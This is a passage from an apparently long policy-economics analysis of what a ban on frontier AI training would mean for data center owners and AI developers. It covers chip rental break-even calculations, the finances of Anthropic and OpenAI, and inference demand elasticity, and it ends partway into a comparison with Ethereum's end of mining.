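Fast connections help somewhat with serving users. Operators often process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, sending the intermediate results between them. The 2 gigabytes in the example would take 0.04 seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second and about 0.6 seconds at 25 gigabits per second. MIRI's draft treats chips connected at speeds above 25 gigabits per second as part of the same cluster. Slowing the connections to prevent training would therefore delay some answers slightly, unless operators kept both stages on the same chips.

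Developers often build training clusters where power is cheap, which may be far from users. Most writing and programming could still run at these sites, because the added delay matters little for such work. Light in optical fiber travels 3,000 kilometers in 15 milliseconds, so a user that far away waits at least 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin, and the text then arrives at its normal pace. The delay is more of a problem for an agent that makes hundreds of calls, one after another, to software near the user, since 300 round trips would add at least nine seconds. Voice conversations also suffer from delay, particularly where the network route is poor.

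### Clusters that already do both

Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports, based on one unnamed source, that Anthropic already schedules training around peak hours for serving users to reduce costs. The report doesn't give the number of chips that switch between the two.

Reinforcement learning is better evidence that the machines can serve users, because the model generates its trial answers, called rollouts, through ordinary inference. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in pre-training, because so much of the work is inference. So part of the R&D compute that a ban would free already runs models much as it would for customers.

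The rental market also suggests that owners can rent former training clusters to new users. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that xAI had used for its own models. Epoch links Anthropic's search for capacity to fast-growing demand for its models, although Anthropic could also use Colossus for training. Older chips were also in demand, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026.

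Anthropic's scheduling suggests that chips used only to serve users would sit partly idle when demand is below its peak. Suppose demand from users averages 60% of its daily peak. A developer with enough chips for the peak can now fill the other 40% of chip-hours with training. Under a ban, it would have to find other work for those hours, such as processing documents overnight at a discount, or leave the chips idle. Customers in other time zones would fill some of those hours, but the chips freed from R&D would need work at night too.

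### Underused data centers in China

Some Chinese data centers meant for AI training have already struggled to find users, according to TechSpot's summary of a March 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review. They were built hastily in central, western and rural China, where local officials had promoted construction with little regard for demand. When demand shifted from training large models to answering requests, customers wanted data centers closer to the main technology hubs.

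Reuters reported in July 2025 that Beijing was planning a national network to sell surplus computing from thousands of data centers backed by local governments (Malay Mail, 2025). A repost of the article gives the centers' utilization as 20 to 30% (Low, 2025).

The official figure for 2026 isn't comparable with the one from 2025, although it looks better. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) puts nationwide rack occupancy at 71.4% at the end of June. A rack counts as occupied once it holds equipment, even if the equipment does nothing, and the national figure covers ordinary data centers as well as those for AI. China was also still building quickly. AI computing capacity grew by 177% over the year to June, according to Yicai's *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026).

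By then Chinese developers couldn't get enough advanced computing while weaker chips sat underused, Liang (2026) reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*. Liang blamed incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. In November Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, described mismatches by chip model, time and region, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

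Most of these problems would be milder for the large American clusters, which have much better chips. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* reports that servers with Huawei's 910B and 910C chips produce one sixth to one third as many tokens a day as those with Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. SemiAnalysis told The Korea Times that some older Chinese buildings can't hold AI servers without expensive alterations.

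The Korea Times also cites a commentary in Study Times, a Communist Party publication, criticizing some centers for buying chips too weak to keep up with evolving models. A training ban would reduce that risk. If models stopped growing, a cluster able to serve the best permitted model today could still serve it several years later, as long as the chips kept working.

The Chinese experience is more worrying for neoclouds. Many of the struggling centers had chips but no established customers, and a neocloud could end up in the same position if its main tenant left. If a developer stopped renting a cluster because it could no longer train there, the neocloud could run open models itself, but it would need a license to offer the developer's models. To replace the developer, it would need a tenant with a model people wanted and more users than the tenant's existing chips could serve.

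## What a cluster earns from inference

If the owner of a former training cluster finds a tenant that wants to serve users, whether the cluster covers its costs depends mostly on the rent, the price of the chips and how many years they stay rented.

### The accounts of one chip

A chip's yearly income is

P × 8,760 × u,

where P is the rental price per hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and u is utilization, meaning the share of those hours that a customer pays for. Out of this the owner pays for electricity, staff and upkeep, and also has to recover the capital it spent. Capital recovery costs

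K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

a year, where K is the cost of the chip with its share of the building, r is the return investors require and n is the chip's useful life in years. Investors call r the hurdle rate, the lowest yearly return at which they consider an investment worthwhile. Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. At a hurdle rate of 10%, every $100 of cost requires about $23 a year if the chip earns for six years, and about $40 a year if it earns for three.

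Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site holds 500,000 chips. The cost to build per chip, K, is then about $76,000, and operating costs are about $1,800 a year per chip, which would include about $1,200 for electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. These figures roughly fit Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip. Sixteen of the older H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. Adding a guess of $14,000 per chip for the network and building brings K to $45,000. Operating costs should also be lower, at perhaps $1,300 a year per chip.

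In August 2026, an H100 rented for nearly $3 an hour and a B200 for $5.50 to $5.80, according to figures from the chip-price tracker Silicon Data in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The table uses rents of $3 and $5.50, a 10% hurdle rate and 80% utilization.

| Per chip | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income at August rents | $21,000 | $38,500 |
| Yearly operating cost | $1,300 | $1,800 |
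| Capital recovery over six years | $10,300 a year | $17,500 a year |
| Break-even rent, six-year life | $1.66 an hour | $2.75 an hour |
| Capital recovery over three years | $18,100 a year | $30,600 a year |
| Break-even rent, three-year life | $2.77 an hour | $4.62 an hour |

At August rents, both chips clear the hurdle even if they last only three years, although the H100 does so by just 8%. If they last six years, rents could fall by almost half before either chip fell short. Halving the useful life raises the break-even rent by about two thirds rather than doubling it, because operating costs stay the same and investors get their money back sooner.

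Break-even rents also depend heavily on utilization. If customers paid for only 60% of the hours, the six-year break-even rents would rise to $2.21 for the H100 and $3.66 for the B200. Raising the hurdle rate to 15% instead would increase them less, to $1.88 and $3.12. The three-year figures are probably somewhat too high, because a building outlasts its first chips and the owner can refill it if new chips are available.

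An owner that has already bought its chips can't get K back by switching them off, so it gains from renting them at any price above the operating cost, which is 19 cents per paid hour for the H100 and 26 cents for the B200. A training ban is therefore unlikely to make owners switch off many working chips for lack of income. But if owners had to compete for tenants, rents could fall far below the level that repays their loans.

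### Rental prices in 2026

In January an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour, according to Silicon Data. That was enough to break even over six years but not over three. Rents then fell before they rose. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites figures from another price tracker, Ornn Data, that show H100 and B200 rents dropping about 23% below their January level in the first quarter. A fall of that size from $2 would have taken the H100 to about $1.54, below its six-year break-even. An owner's income forecast could easily have been wrong by a factor of two within the same year.

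By October rents were well above January's, though reports of the same data disagree about by how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise at 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, an H100 with more memory. The iXBT article gives 54%, 111% and 143%, in the same order. Both cite Ornn Data through Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. One report may have confused the rise since January with the firm's comparison of rents with the chips' expected depreciation.

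Prices are higher still for customers who rent by the hour without a commitment. From October 1, the neocloud Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, up from $3.85 and $7.15, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. A developer that rents a whole cluster for years pays less. Customers who signed contracts a year or two ago also pay less than the market price, so the companies renting to them won't benefit from the rise until those contracts end.

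The rent for Colossus 1 gives an idea of prices for a very large site. According to clawdbytes (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI newsletter, Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of Colossus 2. If the full $15 billion covered Colossus 1 alone, the rent would be $5.71 per H100-equivalent per hour. The real figure must be lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2.

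In China, older machines look less profitable. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from the Shanghai market data company SMM, reported an H100 server on sale for 3.4 million yuan when the highest rent for one in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan a month. A buyer who rented it out continuously would take in 30% of the purchase price each year and need four and a quarter years to earn a 10% return, before paying for electricity. SMM cautions that one quote doesn't establish a market price. In October, its *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reported a bid of 88,000 yuan a month from a renter in Beijing.

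Nebius' accounts also suggest that the operating costs in the table are too low for a real neocloud. In the second quarter of 2026, Nebius reported revenue of $582 million and adjusted EBITDA of $236 million. EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, so it excludes nearly all the costs that capital recovery covers. Nebius' other costs took about 59% of its revenue, whereas operating costs take only 6% of the H100's income at August rents. Nebius was growing fast, so it presumably paid for staff and sites well before they brought in revenue. But even a mature owner pays for sales, software and customer support, which would raise its break-even rent.

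### How many years a chip keeps earning

When a company buys a chip, its accountants spread the cost over the chip's expected life, and each year's share is called depreciation. The owner of a $45,000 chip has spent the same cash whatever lifespan the accountants use, but straight-line depreciation takes $7,500 a year off profit over six years, or $15,000 a year over three.

Late in 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation by assuming overly long lives for their chips, which he called fraud. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that critics consider a life of about three years realistic. A chip may still work after that, but newer chips may do the same job so much more cheaply that its rent falls below what the owner needs.

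Chip rents in 2026 supported the companies Burry criticized. Even the six-year-old A100 rented for more in October than in January. Andreessen Horowitz found that every chip it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if rents had fallen in a straight line over six years. The V100, released almost ten years ago, can still run some medium-sized language models.

However, high rents during a shortage are weaker evidence about chip lifetimes than they seem. The iXBT article points out that the data don't explain the jump in demand or account for limits on hardware, data center space and electricity. Customers may have rented A100s because they couldn't get anything better. A ban on training would put millions of newer chips on the inference market, and the oldest chips would probably lose their customers first because they use the most electricity per answer.

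The effect on newer chips depends on the other rules. If Nvidia could keep selling better inference chips, a three-year life would remain a serious risk for the B200. Under MIRI's limits on new chips, a life of six years or more is much more plausible, provided the chips don't break.

### The developer's saving is the owner's loss

The accounts described so far are the owner's. The rent that the owner earns is a cost to the developer that rents the computing, so a ban on training affects the owner and the developer in opposite ways.

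Drawing on reports in The Information, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its total expenses at $9.7 billion, a loss of $5.2 billion. Of those expenses, $4.1 billion went to computing for training and research. If Anthropic had stopped training, stopped paying for those chips and kept its customers, it would have lost about $1.1 billion. It could have reduced the loss further by dismissing researchers.

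The companies that rented chips to Anthropic would have lost the $4.1 billion. Together, they and Anthropic would have saved little except electricity. If the companies had found new customers for the chips at half the price, they would have recovered about $2 billion.

An owner that rents out 10,000 H100s at $3 an hour each, with 80% utilization, takes in about $210 million a year. If its tenant left and the next one paid only $1.50, income would fall to $105 million. That would still easily cover operating costs, but the chips would return only about 6% a year over six years. An owner that had borrowed most of the purchase price at 9% would lose money.

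Anthropic's later filing for a stock market listing provides a check on the leaked figures, because US rules require such filings to include audited annual accounts. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives the filed revenue for 2025 as $4.59 billion, very close to the leak. The leaked computing costs of $6.8 billion look right as well. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private firms, gives $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter.

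But the leaked loss is probably too small. Epoch took it from a projection that The Information described as optimistic, and it was an EBITDA loss, which excludes depreciation. Anthropic had an operating loss of $5.2 billion in the first nine months of 2025 alone, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Its net loss for the whole year was $41.9 billion, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes $34.3 billion of that to a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments, which cost no cash. Without that change, the loss was about $7.6 billion, so stopping training would have left Anthropic with a loss closer to $3.5 billion than $1.1 billion.

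All of this assumes that the developer can stop paying for the chips, which depends on its contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can leave its SpaceX lease from 2027 with 90 days' notice. If it did, SpaceX would bear the loss. Under a take-or-pay contract, the owner would be protected as long as Anthropic could pay.

### Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026

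In October, Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, and that its adjusted operating margin was 11%, PYMNTS reported. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, puts revenue at $16.96 billion and computing and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion, or $1.72 of revenue per dollar spent, with an adjusted margin of 15%.

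Without the adjustments, Anthropic lost $567 million. The adjusted figures leave out employees' pay in shares and about $2 billion of charges for a program that matches donations. Neither expense uses cash when the company records it, although paying in shares dilutes existing shareholders. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the quarterly statements are unaudited.

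The $1.72 understates the return on inference because the spending also includes research and training. Anthropic doesn't publish the split. If half the computing went to research and training, stopping that work would have saved $4.9 billion and turned the loss into a profit of $4.4 billion. At 30%, the profit would have been $2.4 billion. Even if the share was only 6%, stopping would have let Anthropic break even, so it could almost certainly have made an operating profit without research and training, at least until customers began to leave for lack of better models.

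Data center owners are in a weaker position. About $5 billion of Anthropic's computing in the quarter came from short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. Anthropic blames these contracts for much of its swing from a $974 million profit in the second quarter. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* suggests that temporary discounts from SpaceX had also expired. If a ban halved its need for computing, Anthropic could move the remaining work to its cheaper long-term chips and let nearly all the short-term contracts lapse. The owners who had been earning the highest rents would then be the first to lose that income.

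Anthropic might prefer to keep the chips and serve more users, since it wrote in the filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute". With an even split, each dollar it spent on inference brought in $3.44, so an H100 rented at $3 an hour would earn it about $10. Additional customers are likely to be worth less than existing ones, and Anthropic also has to pay for sales and support. Still, the freed chips could cover their rent even if they earned slightly less than a third of that average. The ban would then not reduce the landlords' income in the short term.

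### OpenAI's accounts and run rate

OpenAI's finances are harder to assess because its figures come from leaks, and reports of its revenue in autumn 2026 differ widely. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources saying annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. In October, PYMNTS put the annualized run rate near $50 billion. In November, The Straits Times, also citing an unnamed source, reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*).

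Growth during the quarter can explain the gap between $40 billion and $50 billion. The quarterly total reflects revenue around the middle of August. At 50% growth per quarter, revenue would have risen another 22% by the end of September, to an annual rate of $49 billion.

Growth during the quarter can't plausibly explain the $70 billion annual rate. To reach that rate on ordinary monthly revenue, OpenAI would have had to earn $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together, which is less per month than it averaged in the second quarter. The higher figure may include contracts that had not yet produced revenue, or sales that OpenAI shares with partners. The $10 billion in quarterly revenue is the safer basis for judging whether OpenAI could pay its rent.

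OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in that quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relied on reports of an investor presentation. The article also gives an adjusted operating margin of −109%. Because 109% of $10 billion in revenue is $10.9 billion, the loss is probably an adjusted figure too, and the full loss could be larger.

The figures for 2025 are better sourced. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites OpenAI's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

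The table repeats the Anthropic calculation for both companies. For OpenAI in 2025, it counts half of the reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending as research and training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026. For the third quarter of that year, the table divides this sum evenly over four quarters and halves the result.

| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating result | Saved by the developer, lost by owners | Result without training | Quality of the figures |
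|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.50 | −5.20 | 4.10 | −1.10 | Leaked; loss probably too small |
| Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | 4.93 | +4.36 | Filed but unaudited; split assumed |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | −20.92 | 8.15 | −12.77 | Audited accounts, leaked; split estimated |
| OpenAI, third quarter 2026 | 10.00 | −10.90 | 6.25 | −4.65 | Leaked, probably adjusted; computing cost and split assumed |

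The two companies have also calculated revenue differently in the past, so the table is a poor guide to which runs its models more efficiently. But the difference in the last column is too large for accounting alone to explain. On these assumptions, research and training would have to take 87% of OpenAI's computing for it to break even under a ban.

If OpenAI still lost more than $4 billion a quarter after it stopped training, it would need new money from investors to keep renting the chips that serve its users. Investors may have little reason to provide it once OpenAI can no longer build better models. OpenAI could close the gap by raising prices, dismissing researchers or showing more advertising. Otherwise it would have to give up some of its inference chips as well as its training chips, or ask the owners of the inference chips to accept a lower rent.

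## Demand for inference if models stop improving

Rents were high in August 2026 because customers wanted more inference than the available chips could supply. A training ban would immediately add chips to the inference market, and the models customers use would gradually stop improving. Owners' income would then depend on whether demand kept growing anyway.

### What forecasters expect

The highest estimate of growth in demand comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026). It suggests that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI couldn't measure demand directly, so it relied on proxies. Google's token count had risen about tenfold in a year, and so had an estimate for all providers, which put the total at 5 billion tokens a second.

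Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips could supply 20 billion a second from a large open model if prompts were short, but only 500 million if each prompt were 128,000 tokens long, which can happen in long agent tasks.

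These estimates are hard to apply to a world without new models. Epoch AI tried to compare supply and demand at a fixed model size and price, but the token counts come from a year in which models improved and many prices changed. Epoch AI also doesn't know which models produced the tokens.

Forecasts in dollars have a similar problem. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, forecast that customers would spend $37.5 billion on rented AI infrastructure in 2026, 55% of it for inference. In August, Gartner (2026) raised the 2026 figure to $42 billion and forecast $66 billion for 2027. It attributed the growth partly to training, so a ban on training would remove some of that spending. Gartner must also be defining this market narrowly, because OpenAI alone had committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A separate forecast by Gartner (2026) put spending on AI models and platforms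 at $64 billion for the year, although Anthropic alone took in $33 billion in the first nine months.

*New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026), a press release from the storage company WEKA, cites a projection by 451 Research that inference will account for 34% of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 and 46% in 2030. Knight's *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (2026) reports a claim by the head of sales at the chipmaker Positron that inference already makes up two thirds of AI workloads, up from 15% in 2023. One figure measures spending and the other workloads, and both companies sell inference equipment, so they benefit if buyers think inference is taking over. Even the 451 Research projection leaves more than half of spending outside inference in 2030, presumably because 451 Research expects training to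 continue.

John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, told CNBC in October that there was more computing capacity than demand and that companies were giving much of it away in free products, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic told investors at about the same time that it couldn't meet demand. Both could be right if free users take up many chips while paying customers wait for the best models. Part of Lovelock's concern was that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had dropped from 140% to 45%. If growth stayed at 45% a quarter, though, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

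How long a glut would last depends on how fast demand grows relative to supply. In the middle case calculated earlier, a complete ban raises the world's inference capacity by 38%. If demand grew tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, customers would absorb the extra capacity in less than four months. If demand grew only threefold while chip sales continued at the old pace, the glut would get worse. With no new chips at all, demand growing by 50% a year would absorb the surplus in about ten months. A cap on chip production, as in MIRI's draft, could therefore matter as much to owners as the growth in demand.

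### What extra supply does to the price

Economists describe customers' response to price by its elasticity, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, the quantity that customers buy is

Q = A × P^(−e),

where P is the price and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how useful the models are. If supply rises k-fold and A stays the same, the price has to change by a factor of k^(−1/e) for customers to use it all. Revenue is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of

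k × k^(−1/e) = k^(1 − 1/e).

At e = 1, extra supply leaves revenue unchanged. Below 1, extra supply reduces revenue, because the price falls by more than use rises. The table shows the effect of the 38% increase in world capacity and of a doubling, assuming that chip rents fall in proportion to the price of inference.

| Rise in inference supply | Elasticity | Price of inference | Revenue from inference | H100 rent, starting at $3 an hour |
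|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.7 | −37% | −13% | $1.89 |
| 38% | 1.0 | −28% | No change | $2.17 |
| 38% | 1.5 | −19% | +11% | $2.42 |
| Doubling | 0.7 | −63% | −26% | $1.11 |
| Doubling | 1.0 | −50% | No change | $1.50 |
| Doubling | 1.5 | −37% | +26% | $1.89 |

An H100 needs to earn about $1.66 an hour to break even over six years. It would still earn that after a 38% increase in serving capacity at all three elasticities, but after a doubling it would earn that only at an elasticity of 1.5. The 38% increase is more realistic if most chips and models compete with each other, and the doubling is more realistic if customers of OpenAI and Anthropic won't accept substitutes, because those developers could roughly double their own serving capacity.

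Higher revenue from inference wouldn't leave owners better off, because they would lose the rent they now earn from training. Suppose an owner rents out two H100s at $3 an hour each, one for training and one for inference. After a ban on training, both are used for inference, and at a demand elasticity of 1.5 each rents for $1.89. The owner's income from inference rises from $3 to $3.78 an hour, but total income falls from $6 to $3.78. More elastic demand would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. Whatever the elasticity, the rent would return to $3 only if customers wanted twice as much inference as before at the old price.

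Good estimates of e for AI are scarce. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the short-run elasticity just above one. At 1.1, doubling supply would raise revenue from inference by about 6%, and the H100 would rent for $1.60, slightly too little to break even over six years. The long-run elasticity is probably higher, because companies need time to build products around cheaper inference. But estimates from price changes on individual models can be too high, because a customer who switches to a discounted model adds to that model's use without adding to total demand.

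Estimates of e based on prices and spending in 2026 could easily be wrong. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, Fortune (2026) reported in September, using data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, as Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Combining these changes gives an elasticity of about 1.6, but that number means very little because the periods don't match and many customers would have bought more even at constant prices. Ramp's average also falls whenever a company moves to a cheaper model, even if no developer has cut a price.

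### How inference capacity outgrew raw computing

A ban would add to a supply that was already growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 had 4.6 times as much combined capacity to run agents as those sold by the same quarter of 2025, but only 2.6 times the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

This finding is based on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to a context of 262,000 tokens that the chip has already processed and stored. The chip does fairly little new arithmetic, so its score depends heavily on the size and speed of its memory and on its connections to other chips. Support for less precise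 numbers also raises the score.

Newer chips improved on all of this at once. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200 by the index, but a much smaller advantage in peak arithmetic. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power but about 73% of its capacity for agents. The estimate has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, which reflects uncertainty about chip sales but not about software quality. In a test with the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

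Owners of older clusters face a greater risk from this than the 38% figure implies. If a GB300 rented for $8 an hour and did eight times as much agent work as an H200, a customer would have no reason to pay more than $1 an hour for an H200 once GB300s were plentiful. The freed H100s and H200s would also add less agent inference than their number suggests, so they would lower its price less.

Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the next step, from GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, should bring about 2.2 times as much per chip. Nvidia claims up to 30 times the output per megawatt for the same step (Koparkar 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Output per megawatt and output per chip are different measures, but such a large gap is a good reason to be wary of Nvidia's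 figure.

### Why demand could hold up

Most companies still use very little AI. According to SemiAnalysis, the median company among Ramp's customers spends $136 a year per employee, while the company at the 90th percentile spends about $7,300 and the one at the 99th almost $90,000. Even many technology-minded companies in the Fortune 500 spend well under $2,000 per employee. If the median company increased its spending tenfold, it would still spend less than $2,000. SemiAnalysis concludes that business use has plenty of room to grow.

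This growth wouldn't require better models if companies are slow to adopt AI because they haven't yet reorganized their work around it. If they have instead tried the current models and found them too unreliable, spending could stay low until better models arrive. The heaviest spenders are also a poor guide to what an ordinary company might buy, because some are AI start-ups that resell OpenAI's or Anthropic's models inside their own products.

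Agents could raise demand even if the number of users stayed the same. Koparkar cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, showing that agent workloads consume 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. When an agent researches a company, it reads financial databases, news and filings, and each step adds to the text the model must take into account at the next. According to WEKA's press release, a chip often has to discard this text to make room for other users, then process it again when the agent resumes. This wastes computing but also keeps chips rented. WEKA and Nvidia both sell products for such work, so their figures may describe unusually demanding cases.

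If 5% of a company's requests moved from chat to agents, its token use would rise by 70% (0.95 + 0.05 × 15 = 1.7). That alone would more than absorb a 38% increase in supply, if the company was willing to pay for the tokens. Existing models can already do much of this work.

The shortages of 2026 also suggest that some demand is unmet for lack of chips. Anthropic had frequent outages in the spring because its programming tool was so popular, according to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*, and it reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. Customers who hit those limits would presumably use some of the freed capacity at current prices, but a shortage at peak hours doesn't show that anyone would pay for the same chips at night.

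### Why demand could weaken

Large customers had begun cutting their AI spending before any ban. Fortune reported that the top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data, which account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. One month of data is weak evidence of a trend, but a small group of companies can move the whole market. Goldman Sachs has gone further, according to MacCarthy and Klaus, prohibiting employees who aren't engineers from using advanced AI tools and citing risk, expense and productivity.

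Companies are also moving to cheaper models. The frontier models' share of use in Ramp's data fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Mint reports that businesses increasingly use inexpensive open-weight models from China for some tasks. One such model, Kimi K2.6, cost $4 per million output tokens in May, which Epoch AI put at less than a seventh of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Any data center owner with suitable chips can serve an open model, so competition should push its price toward the cost of running it and leave neoclouds little profit.

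Efficiency gains reduce the computing that each task needs. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any other transformative technology in history, according to an Epoch AI report that Stewart (2026) summarizes in *The Epoch Brief*. Much of that fall comes from training small new models to match large old ones. A strict training ban would stop such training, and MIRI's draft would also restrict research into faster inference. Customers could still switch to existing cheap models, but after that, new small models would no longer arrive to reduce demand for computing further.

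### Do customers pay for the newest model?

Ramp's data for July 2026, which Willison reproduces, are the closest thing to a public breakdown of revenue by model age. Opus 4.8 received 28% of businesses' spending on Anthropic, and Fable 5, which was newer, more capable and more expensive, received 8%. The three listed models from late 2025 received 3% in total, which is less than a twentieth of the 63% that went to all ten listed models.

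Customers quickly left the 2025 models for better ones at similar or lower prices, and a training ban would stop such replacements from appearing. Their switching therefore doesn't show that they would lose interest in AI if owners had to keep serving the same models for years. A company that depends on Opus 4.8 for its programming has no obvious reason to stop paying in 2028 if nothing better exists.

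New models may also bring in spending that wouldn't otherwise exist. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by 35% between the start of the third quarter and late August. The Financial Times, as quoted by Willison, credits the July launch of GPT-5.6 with reviving revenue after a sluggish start to the year. The launch may have won customers from competitors, attracted people new to AI or led existing customers to use more. Customers won from competitors don't add to demand for the industry as a whole, and the revenue figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from them. Anthropic's revenue also rose sharply over the summer, so OpenAI's growth probably didn't come only from Anthropic's customers.

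### The case for turning to inference

MacCarthy and Klaus argued in November that developers should welcome the chance to spend less on training. They think existing models are capable enough for almost all normal business uses, and that fitting them into companies' work is the harder task. They draw on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology whose adoption will require decades of restructuring. If that is right, a cluster could earn money from today's models for a long time.

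Their main evidence about customers is that spending on Fable 5 had leveled off at about 11% of revenue from Anthropic's tools. The figure comes from the Financial Times, which took it from Ramp's data on 70,000 businesses, so it is a share of what those businesses spend on Anthropic, not of Anthropic's total revenue. Ramp Economics Lab's letter *Cracks in the AI thesis* also calls Fable 5's uptake slower than expected.

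High prices explain part of this. Fortune reported that Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Politics also played a part. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign users a few days after the model's June launch, and Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone, according to Gizmodo. It returned on July 1. Ramp's chief economist also blamed data-retention rules that the administration imposed, 赵 reports in *AI商业模式遭冲击？*. Slow sales under these conditions are weak evidence that businesses don't want better models.

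The same article reports that Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, had already overtaken Fable 5 in business spending. Opus 5 itself came from new training. So customers may no longer be willing to pay whatever the strongest model costs, but still want better value for their money each year. A ban would end those improvements in value too, which MacCarthy and Klaus don't consider.

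They caution that a business built on inference might fail, partly because productivity gains so far have been modest. They cite a Bank of England estimate that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. They also point out that Anthropic lowered its target valuation from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and take this as a sign that investors no longer expect exponential growth in AI use.

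MacCarthy and Klaus's argument concerns a slower build-out of data centers, which would keep computing scarce and support its price. A training ban would at first make computing more plentiful and lower its price, because it would release all the training chips at once. Developers that rent computing might benefit, but data center owners would need use to keep growing, and MacCarthy and Klaus doubt that it will.

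### When Ethereum ended mining

Owners of graphics chips have lost their main market in a single day before. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used to pay new coins to miners, most of whom used graphics cards to compete at solving numerical puzzles. On September 15, 2022, it switched to a system in which people who deposit coins confirm the transactions, and it stopped paying miners.

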